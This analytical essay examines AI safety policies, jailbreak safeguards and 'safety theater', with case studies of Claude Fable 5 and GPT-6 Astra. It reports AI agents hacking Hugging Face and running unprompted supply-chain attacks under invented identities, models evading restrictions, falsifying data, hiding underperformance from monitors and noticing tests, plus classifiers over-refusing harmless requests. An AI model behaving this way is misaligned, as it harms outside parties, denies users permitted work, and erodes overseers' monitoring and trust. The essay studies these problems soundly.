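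This finding doesn't refute the critics, because the classifiers that the policy pushed Anthropic to build were also what it required for release. If the policy blocked release until safeguards were in place and then allowed it, one would expect both better safeguards and more releases.

The defenders' expectations about pausing held up less well. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements, but before it reached a level whose requirements it couldn't meet, it removed its general commitment to pause. People still disagree about what it had promised. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier essay on if-then commitments, which said that companies would delay "if needed" to have safeguards ready. The commenter granted that the essay didn't explicitly mention pausing while other companies kept going, but thought it would be strange to exclude that case without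 saying so. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 are closer to what the defenders had in mind, though they were also a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

As the critics predicted, companies weakened their promises under pressure. A senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely in February 2024 that voluntary rules work only until companies get close to human-level AI, when competition overrides them. Two years later, Anthropic cited competition as a main reason for version 3.0.

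It is harder to show that the policies helped companies avoid restrictions. Companies kept building stronger models, but they might have done so without any policy. The critics would need evidence that a policy persuaded someone not to stop a release or pass a stricter law. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, comes closest to this argument in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. He blames the companies for the race they now use as an excuse, saying they stalled regulation instead of pushing to make their voluntary commitments law. Anthropic says it wanted governments to act, but they moved too slowly.

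### Motives

A policy's text shows how much freedom a company has kept for itself, and comparing versions shows which promises it gave up and when. The text is much weaker evidence of the company's motives. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy could read the same whether the company sincerely feared handing the lead to less careful competitors or mainly wanted to keep selling its models. Strict wording doesn't establish motives either, because a company can easily make demanding promises about what it will do after crossing a threshold if it expects never to admit crossing one.

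A company's actions when caution is expensive are better evidence, but they can also be ambiguous. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Version 3.4 of the company's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, so the policy is compatible with the decision but doesn't explain it. The pause also may not have been a financial sacrifice, since Anthropic's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

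## Release records from 2025 and 2026

A company's releases show how it applies its policy when it has a valuable model ready. Three questions help to compare each release with the critics' argument:

1. Did the developer cite layered safeguards as the reason it could release the model?
2. Did the safeguards perform as claimed?
3. Is there evidence that total risk rose?

Developers usually give their reason for a release in the announcement. Judging how well the safeguards work requires tests, preferably by outsiders trying to defeat them. To judge total risk, one also has to estimate what the developer would have done without the safeguards.

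### Human feedback and Claude Opus 4

Trammell argued in 2024, before today's classifiers, that one safeguard, reinforcement learning from human feedback, encourages releases. OpenAI's early products fit this claim. The company gave selected developers access to GPT-3 in 2020 without this training, and released ChatGPT, which had it, to the public in November 2022.

But human feedback also made models much better at following instructions. OpenAI would have had a more attractive product even if the training had done nothing for safety, so the timing can't show which improvement led to the release. Classifiers are a better test because they add nothing to what a model can do and annoy customers when they block harmless requests. If a company holds a model back until it has classifiers, it's probably because they make the model safer, or at least make it look safer.

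Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, before it had established whether the model needed them. It said that adopting stronger safeguards early simplifies releases. Its policy required the stronger safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was well below the danger threshold. Without them, Anthropic would have had to finish that assessment before the launch, so the safeguards probably allowed an earlier release.

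Early tests suggested that these safeguards would substantially reduce successful jailbreaks, though Anthropic expected attackers to find new ones. Anthropic did not intend the safeguards to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to hide single facts that anyone can look up. Their effect on total risk depends on how dangerous Opus 4 was. If it was below the threshold, the safeguards reduced a risk that was already small. If it was above, they let Anthropic release a dangerous model sooner, though with more protection than any earlier Claude model had.

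### Claude Fable 5 and its safeguards

The evidence that safeguards enable releases is much clearer for Claude Fable 5. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer models of that strength to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, saying its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

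On the same day, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the less protected version of the same model, only to Glasswing partners, so access depended on the level of protection. Anthropic's wish to release the model also led it to improve the safeguards. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them.

Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Anyone could already use Opus 4.8, so its answer gives an attacker nothing new. A mistaken flag also inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would, which makes it easier for Anthropic to set the classifiers cautiously.

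The safeguards still disrupted considerable legitimate use. Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to a fallback, because Anthropic wanted to release it as soon as it safely could, even with overly broad safeguards. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because attackers are rare, even a low trigger rate can affect mostly honest users. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers trigger in 5% of sessions, then a million sessions would include 50,000 with a fallback. At most 100 of those would be malicious, so at least 99.8% of the affected sessions would belong to honest users.

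Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for flaws, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing they found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Professional testers found none on long tasks either, although the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied with none of the harmful requests.

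Anthropic also found that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Nobody in that test tried to evade the classifiers, so it measured only how well they recognize undisguised attacks. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them widely. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

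### The bypass and the export-control order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

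The Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this revealed no capability unique to Fable 5. In its own tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic considered this routine defensive work, which the classifiers were supposed to block only because it had given them a wide safety margin.

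The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the report shows only what the researchers obtained, and others might have obtained more.

Anthropic's argument about the margin resembles NASA's argument for flying the space shuttle with eroded O-rings. Anthropic is in a better position than NASA was, because it expected some jailbreaks to reach the margin and built the margin for that purpose. But the argument still depends on knowing how far a jailbreak technique can go.

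The government treated the bypass as serious enough to restrict Fable 5 three days after its public release, while customers complained that the model refused too much. There was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic's tests on weaker models address only the first of these criteria.

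The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

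The strict settings were meant to be temporary, since Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives. A more accurate classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more attacks, but just making a classifier less sensitive would let more attacks through. A company could therefore use strict safeguards to justify a release and relax them once the model had many users. Tests at launch would not detect this kind of risk compensation, so outsiders would need to repeat them after each change.

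### The Hugging Face incident and the August warning

While OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it was dealing with an accident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack on an assigned target. OpenAI traced the incident, which did not involve Astra, to the test's hardest problems.

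OpenAI tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that the ones it was then using for customers would have prevented the break-in. Stopping an attack is easier after seeing how it happened, so this is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop the next one. But if the conclusion is right, OpenAI already had safeguards adequate to prevent the break-in and had not applied them to its own test.

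OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to isolate its training systems, control their network access and expand monitoring. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, and it gave its warning the next day. OpenAI kept some large training runs for future versions paused for longer and restarted the main one on August 28.

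On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. A model qualifies for it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In one assessment OpenAI describes, experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and no advice. After 29 hours, it had built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox in a version of the browser that lacked some defenses. It needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release.

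Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, although none of its attacks on fully hardened targets succeeded.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its warning. After its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report about the safeguards, the company's leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Access to the most advanced cyber capabilities was more limited and began with a small group of testers. Like the developer of Fable 5, OpenAI said its safeguards were the reason it could release the model, and it kept the less restricted version for selected users.

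### How strong Astra's safeguards were at launch

In OpenAI's cyberattack jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. These rates cover the model alone and may exaggerate Astra's improvement over Sol. OpenAI had used other AI models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Attackers who design new prompts for Astra will probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time. However, half of the test prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply learned to recognize those prompts.

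If the rates are right, the share of attacks that get past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8. If the damage from each successful attack grew in proportion to the number of challenges Astra solved for Irregular, a factor of about 2.5, expected harm would fall by almost half. Attacks would then have to become about 1.9 times as common to cancel the benefit. The damage assumption is the weak point in this calculation, because a model that can break into a kind of system that was previously out of reach might cause far more than 2.5 times as much damage.

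The complete set of safeguards appeared stronger. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which gave them a large advantage over ordinary attackers. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That is a reason not to assume Astra's safeguards will hold for long.

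Astra's safeguards also hindered defenders, who often write a sample exploit to check whether a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with standard access and 92% with the special access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders.

### Better behavior and weaker monitoring

Astra generally behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's tests but was harder to monitor. OpenAI disclosed both findings at launch.

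| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehavior flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Followed instructions to change how it wrote its chain of thought (medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Hidden underperformance that a chain-of-thought monitor caught, after instructions to evade it | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

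OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. It was still confident about the release because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI in effect relied on a stronger layer to make up for a weaker one.

Both sets of results could have a common cause. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test, and hid its reasoning the rest of the time, would also get good behavior scores and be hard to monitor. Nothing shows that Astra is such a model, but it did mention the possibility of an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned this possibility, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That check is useful, but it can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

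Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days with Astra. It found that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

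OpenAI's monitors also check a model's actions, which makes up for some of the lost information. In one test, a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions caught every successful attack on a planted target, even when OpenAI had told Astra to hide the attack. Subtler sabotage sometimes went undetected. The monitor for customers runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

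### Later tests by the AI Security Institute

In a supply-chain attack, someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. On September 28, the AI Security Institute published a test of whether Astra would attempt one without being asked. The institute gave models a difficult cybersecurity exercise in a simulation with apparent internet access. Constantin reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) that Astra carried out a full attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. In a typical run, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to submit it.

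OpenAI's system card included earlier results from this test but no figure for Sol. The comparison reverses the ranking in OpenAI's own tests, where Sol was far more likely to overstep, so a model that behaves well in one kind of situation may not in another. In the ten scenarios most likely to produce attacks, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when the institute stated more plainly that anything not listed was off limits.

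Astra may have attacked because it recognized that it was in a simulation where nobody would suffer, which the institute named as the main limitation. If that is why it attacked, the result is weaker evidence of danger, just as Astra's awareness of tests weakens the evidence that it behaves well.

For its next major test, the institute tested Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. It published the results on December 1. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the later version broke in on all 12 attempts, once in 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated computing cost of $50. No security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, the UK's cyber security agency urged organizations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's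 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

In both tests, the AI Security Institute switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results therefore don't describe the public version. They are evidence about severity, not about how likely the safeguards are to fail.

Testing without safeguards can cause harm. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an earlier evaluation in which agents with open internet access and some safety filters turned off took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, took 17 of them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing company had found similar incidents. OpenAI stressed that its models had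 fewer safeguards in these tests than in ordinary use. That is a fair defense of the public models, but evaluators have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, so they need other ways to contain it.

### Gemini 4 Argon as a contrast

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, it restricted who could use the model. Restricting access reduces exposure directly, so safety depends less on whether the company has judged its safeguards correctly. If a classifier misses ten times as many attacks as its developer believed, the error does far less damage with a thousand vetted users than with a hundred million unvetted ones.

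However, restricted access doesn't prove that a company is cautious, because the company may be short of computing power. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model was. Restrictions may also be brief. The general release of Fable 5 came only about two months after the limited release of Mythos Preview. Argon therefore shows that companies can control exposure differently, but it is not evidence that Google compensates less than its rivals.

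### Answers to the three questions

Anthropic and OpenAI both said that safeguards allowed them to release Fable 5 and Astra. A company that planned to release a model anyway might say the same thing to sound responsible, so the companies' actions are better evidence. Both delayed general access while they improved the safeguards, and both kept less protected versions for selected users. For Opus 4, the evidence shows only that safeguards made the release simpler. The claim about human feedback remains a plausible guess, because the same training also made the product better.

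The safeguards mostly met the companies' specific claims. The Amazon bypass, for example, did not contradict Anthropic's report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But the claim that mattered most for Astra's release, that its safeguards were sufficient, is so vague that almost no result short of a disaster could prove it wrong. The most striking public tests since the launch don't show whether the safeguards are sufficient either, because the AI Security Institute ran them with the safeguards off.

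Whether total risk rose depends on what Anthropic would have done without the safeguards. It held back Mythos Preview for two months, which suggests that it would also have kept Fable 5 restricted in the short run. In that case, the general release added whatever misuse gets past the classifiers. But those two months can't show how long Anthropic would have waited.

The comparison also depends on other developers, because some publish models that anyone can download, and attackers can often remove the safeguards from these. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarizes a finding that two such models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persisted, withholding Fable 5 would have delayed attackers' access to similar abilities by months but not prevented it. The institute cautioned that the finding does not predict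 whether downloadable models will match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview. A wide release could also shorten the delay, since rivals could train on the model's answers. Anthropic built its distillation classifiers partly to prevent such training.

A release may reduce risk by helping defenders repair software before attackers exploit it, but not all of this benefit comes from general release. Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to secure critical software while the public had no access to it. The defensive benefit of releasing Fable 5 therefore includes only the additional repairs made by people outside that program, and the classifiers block many of their security requests.

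The incidents so far can't settle the matter, because the Hugging Face break-in and the UK institute's accident both happened during tests and did not result from public access to a new model. The lack of a catastrophe since June is also weak evidence. If a release doubled the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%, three months without one would be 99.5% likely, compared with 99.75% if the risk had not changed.

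## Tests of the claim that AI safeguards are safety theater

Anthropic and OpenAI cited safeguards to justify releasing Fable 5 and Astra. Some critics think safeguards like these do little except make people feel safer. If the critics are right, a company that takes more risk because of its safeguards gets little protection from them, and almost all of the extra risk adds to total harm.

The charge began with physical security. According to Popik, in *Security Theater*, the security expert Bruce Schneier first used the term "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, for measures that provide a feeling of security without the reality. Schneier (2009), in *Beyond Security Theater*, gave the example of National Guard troops who stood with no bullets in their guns in US airports after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

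Schneier thinks security theater is sometimes good. *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) describes a hospital where newborns wore radio tags that set off an alarm if someone carried them out of the maternity ward. Abductions were so rare, about 1 in 375,000 births, that he thought the tags mainly reassured mothers. He approved because the mothers' fear was greater than the danger. Theater does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are. According to *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a listener at one of his talks pointed out that a reassuring measure can become harmful later if the danger grows and people stay calm. That could easily happen with AI, where a safeguard may stay the same while the model behind it becomes more capable.

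Critics who call AI safeguards safety theater make three main complaints: filters block harmless requests while missing harmful ones, safety testing is too vague to establish anything, and safety scores mostly measure general capability. Maeda and Buening (2026), in *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, make a broader complaint about humanlike AI. They object to treating the harm it does to users as a malfunction or a user's mistake, and want outside regulators to hold companies accountable instead.

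### The removal test

A layer is theater if removing it would not measurably change harm while its presence changes what people believe.

| | Its presence reassures people | Its presence reassures nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it would increase harm | Visible protection | Hidden protection |
| Removing it would not change harm | Theater | Wasted effort |

A safeguard can reassure people other than users. For example, a classifier that no customer has heard of can still reassure the executives who approve a release.

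Removing one layer at a time can hide the effect of safeguards that back each other up. If two filters catch exactly the same 90% of attacks, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both raises the number of successful attacks tenfold. Testers therefore have to remove layers in groups as well as one at a time. They also need enough attempts, because a test with 300 attacks can easily miss the effect of a layer that stops one attack in 50.

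### Why a working filter seems to make only mistakes

Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

real detections: 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 flags are on harmful requests. The rest are mistakes, and the people whose harmless requests were flagged are the ones likely to complain. Yet the filter has cut the number of harmful requests that get through from 100 to 5. A long list of absurd refusals, such as the one Fable 5's cautious classifiers produced, is therefore poor evidence that a filter is safety theater.

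The false alarms do matter if people have to review the flags. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so reviewers could easily stop paying attention, as many people seem to do with permission prompts. If the filter blocks requests automatically, a bored reviewer can't let an attack through by ignoring the flag. But if the filter only alerts the reviewer, and the reviewer recognizes 60% of the 95 real attacks it flags, only 57 are stopped.

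Small differences in the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter flags, greatly change the reviewer's job. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation on one set of harmless prompts. The table shows the example at each of these rates, assuming the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful requests in each case.

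| False-positive rate | False alarms | Flags per real detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 |
| 0.6% | 5,999 | 64 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 106 |
| 2.2% | 21,998 | 233 |

The same filter can perform much worse on different material. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers AI systems that act through a physical or simulated body. In its tests, Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked them at the perception stage and on 18.4% when it checked the agent's plan. False alarms were the main reason that agents with guardrails completed fewer safe tasks.

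*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and found that some, including the ShieldGemma series, blocked safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. These models are annoying, but they aren't safety theater if they stop harm that would otherwise occur. A filter is useless as a detector only if it flags harmful and harmless requests at about the same rate.

### What individual layers add

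A filter that detects harmful requests well still adds nothing if the model would have refused the same requests anyway. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) came close to a full removal test. They protected a small open model, Vicuna-7B, with seven safeguards and ran automated attacks that adapted to the defenses in place. They made 300 attempts in each condition and measured how many of 100 harmless requests the system refused.

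| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| The other six, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model, a classifier that checks prompts and answers, provided nearly all the protection. Removing it from the full set would let 57% of attacks succeed instead of 2%. Removing the other six safeguards would make no detectable difference to the success rate of these attacks, and the system would refuse far fewer harmless requests. The layers also interfered with one another, together refusing 23 harmless requests that none of them had refused alone.

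The six other safeguards may still be useful. One of them blocked none of the prompts in the main test but blocked every prompt in a test of another type of attack, cutting the success rate from 32% to zero. The guard model also did worse against a different attack method, which succeeded 19% of the time. Whether a layer fails the removal test therefore depends on who is attacking and how. Vicuna-7B is also old and weak, and Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled the safeguards themselves, so their results don't describe the layers around a current commercial model.

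In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests to a newer model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, limiting each monitor to flagging 1% of harmless requests. All seven caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of between 1.1 and 6.4.

In the part of the test where the model was most compliant, it answered 340 of the 647 requests at least once in eight tries. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests the model refused but only 4% of those it answered. gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open classifier, caught 63% and 55%. Removing Llama Guard 3 would have let through only about 14 more requests that the model would answer, compared with about 187 for gpt-oss-safeguard. A standard test would also credit both monitors for catching many requests that the model would have refused anyway.

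Adding monitors didn't solve the problem. Karne held false alarms to 1% and tested the monitors on 344 requests that the model sometimes answered. The best single monitor missed 153, and all seven together missed 184. To keep combined false alarms at 1%, each monitor has to flag less than it would alone, so a developer that adds layers without accepting more false alarms can end up catching fewer attacks. Retraining can at least partly fix this weakness. After Karne retrained one monitor, its detection of requests the model would answer rose from 24% to 89%.

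A model with a guardrail can refuse most harmful requests even if the guardrail does nothing. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the model's refusals and the guardrail's refusals separately. The same guardrail produced 0%, 41–45% or 99% of all refusals, depending on the test setting. In one comparison, one protected system refused all 100 harmful requests and another refused 91. The guardrail produced 99 of the first system's refusals and none of the second's.

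Those shares don't measure how much harm a guardrail prevents, because the model might have refused the blocked requests itself. Zhang and colleagues also measured attack success with and without guardrails on a model that answered harmful requests more readily. One guardrail cut successful attacks from 60% to 2%. Two others left them at 59% and 61%, so removing either would have made little difference in that setting.

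### Whether testing establishes anything

In red-teaming, people or AI systems act as attackers to find a model's flaws. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six such exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model.

The red-teaming exercises often had vague goals. Hired members of the public had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept trying the same kind of attack because it worked easily. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the testers' findings. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater".

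Feffer and colleagues mainly criticized how companies and officials used red-teaming results. In every case, red-teaming had exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. No exercise stopped a release, which is ambiguous because a developer can fix a flaw and then release the model. However, Feffer and colleagues warned that conflicts of interest may keep a company's own testers from ever recommending that the company block a release, and that outside testers often lack the power to block one.

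Doubts about AI red teaming persisted in 2025. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether the practice works, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* objected that red teaming still focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models.

Some tests now have a precise goal and results that can embarrass a developer. The research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A buyer or regulator can act on that difference. A reported bypass also led to a government response that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

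The UK AI Security Institute has developed a model that estimates overall risk from red-teaming results, tests of dangerous capabilities, and assumptions about attackers. The estimate is no more reliable than those assumptions, but critics can dispute each one.

### Whether safety scores measure safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' capability ranking with their rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

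| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −67% |

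The charge fits the first three tests but not the others. A high correlation means that the developer would probably have got much of the improvement just by building a more capable model, so the score is weak evidence that its safety work succeeded. The improvement may still be real, since a model that believes fewer falsehoods may be safer.

A model's resistance to attack seems to be largely separate from its capability. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). The institute thought the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company put into them. This is evidence that the safetywashing charge doesn't apply to tests of resistance to misuse.

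A score can mislead without tracking capability, though. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. About 52.7% of the records are. A program that always answered "unsafe" would find every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time, which gives

2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

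on the benchmark's main measure, F1. That beats five of the 21 models tested, although the program can't tell safe from unsafe at all.

Wang and colleagues also found that the correlation with capability depended on how they scored the answers. Scores on a test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with accuracy on safe records alone. R-Judge and two other agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently, which is unsurprising because they test different behavior. A company could therefore mislead people by publishing only its best result, even if that result is accurate. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines five evaluations and measures both how often models refuse harmful requests and how often they answer harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything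 should not score well.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders of imperfect safeguards reply that a filter can be useful even if every determined attacker eventually gets past it. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and these extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as if the model had no safeguards. That evidence alone might make the safeguards look like theater.

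The institute compared the effort needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, and more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the later one. A novice would probably need far longer. The two systems may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the safeguards as a removal test would, but the improvement came after several companies added more layers.

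Extra attempts also give the developer more chances to notice an attacker. Suppose each attempt carries a 2% chance that the developer detects it and closes the account. An attacker who needs five attempts will escape detection about 90% of the time, compared with about 2% for one who needs 200. The filter and the monitoring are therefore much more effective together than either would be alone. This advantage shrinks if the attacker can easily open new accounts, or if the first attacker to succeed publishes the method before the developer fixes the weakness.

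The institute says safeguards also provide an "adaptation buffer" between when defenders learn of a dangerous capability and when malicious people can easily use it. Governments and companies can use this period to strengthen their defenses, but if they do nothing, the safeguard has only postponed the harm. If Grok 4.5 could give attackers the same help for $300, removing Fable 5's safeguards might not increase harm much.

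### What people believe about visible safeguards

The layer tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, Karne, and Zhang and colleagues covered only the first half of the removal test. They measured what safeguards stopped, but not whether anyone felt safer because of them. Both measurements are needed because a guardrail that stops nothing is theater only if somebody relies on it.

Warnings reassured some people in Li and colleagues' experiment with compromised AI agents, but the experiment had no group without warnings for comparison. A direct test would show the same AI answers to three groups: one with no visible safeguard, one with a working safeguard, and one with a safety label but no working safeguard. Researchers would then ask participants how many answers they thought were wrong and record how often they checked the answers.

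Even if a test found that the empty label increased trust, people might not be trusting the answers too much. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong, but people without a label think 20% are. A label that lowers their estimate to 5% is theater, but it corrects an exaggerated fear, like the tags on the newborns. If the label lowers their estimate to 1%, it creates false confidence, and people may stop checking answers they would have been right to doubt.

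## Contracts, laws and incidents at the boundary between providers and deployers

People can also trust a safeguard because they assume another company installed or tested it. A toymaker that puts a chatbot in a teddy bear may assume the chatbot's developer has made it safe, while the developer assumes the toymaker has tested the bear.

Many AI models reach the public through several companies. A provider such as OpenAI trains the model, a cloud host such as Microsoft's Azure may run it and sell access, and a deployer builds it into a product for users. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

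| Party | Safeguards it can usually change or switch off | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Refusal training, monitoring, customers' access | Who uses the finished product and how the deployer advertises it |
| Cloud host | Filters on requests and answers | What the deployer has promised its users |
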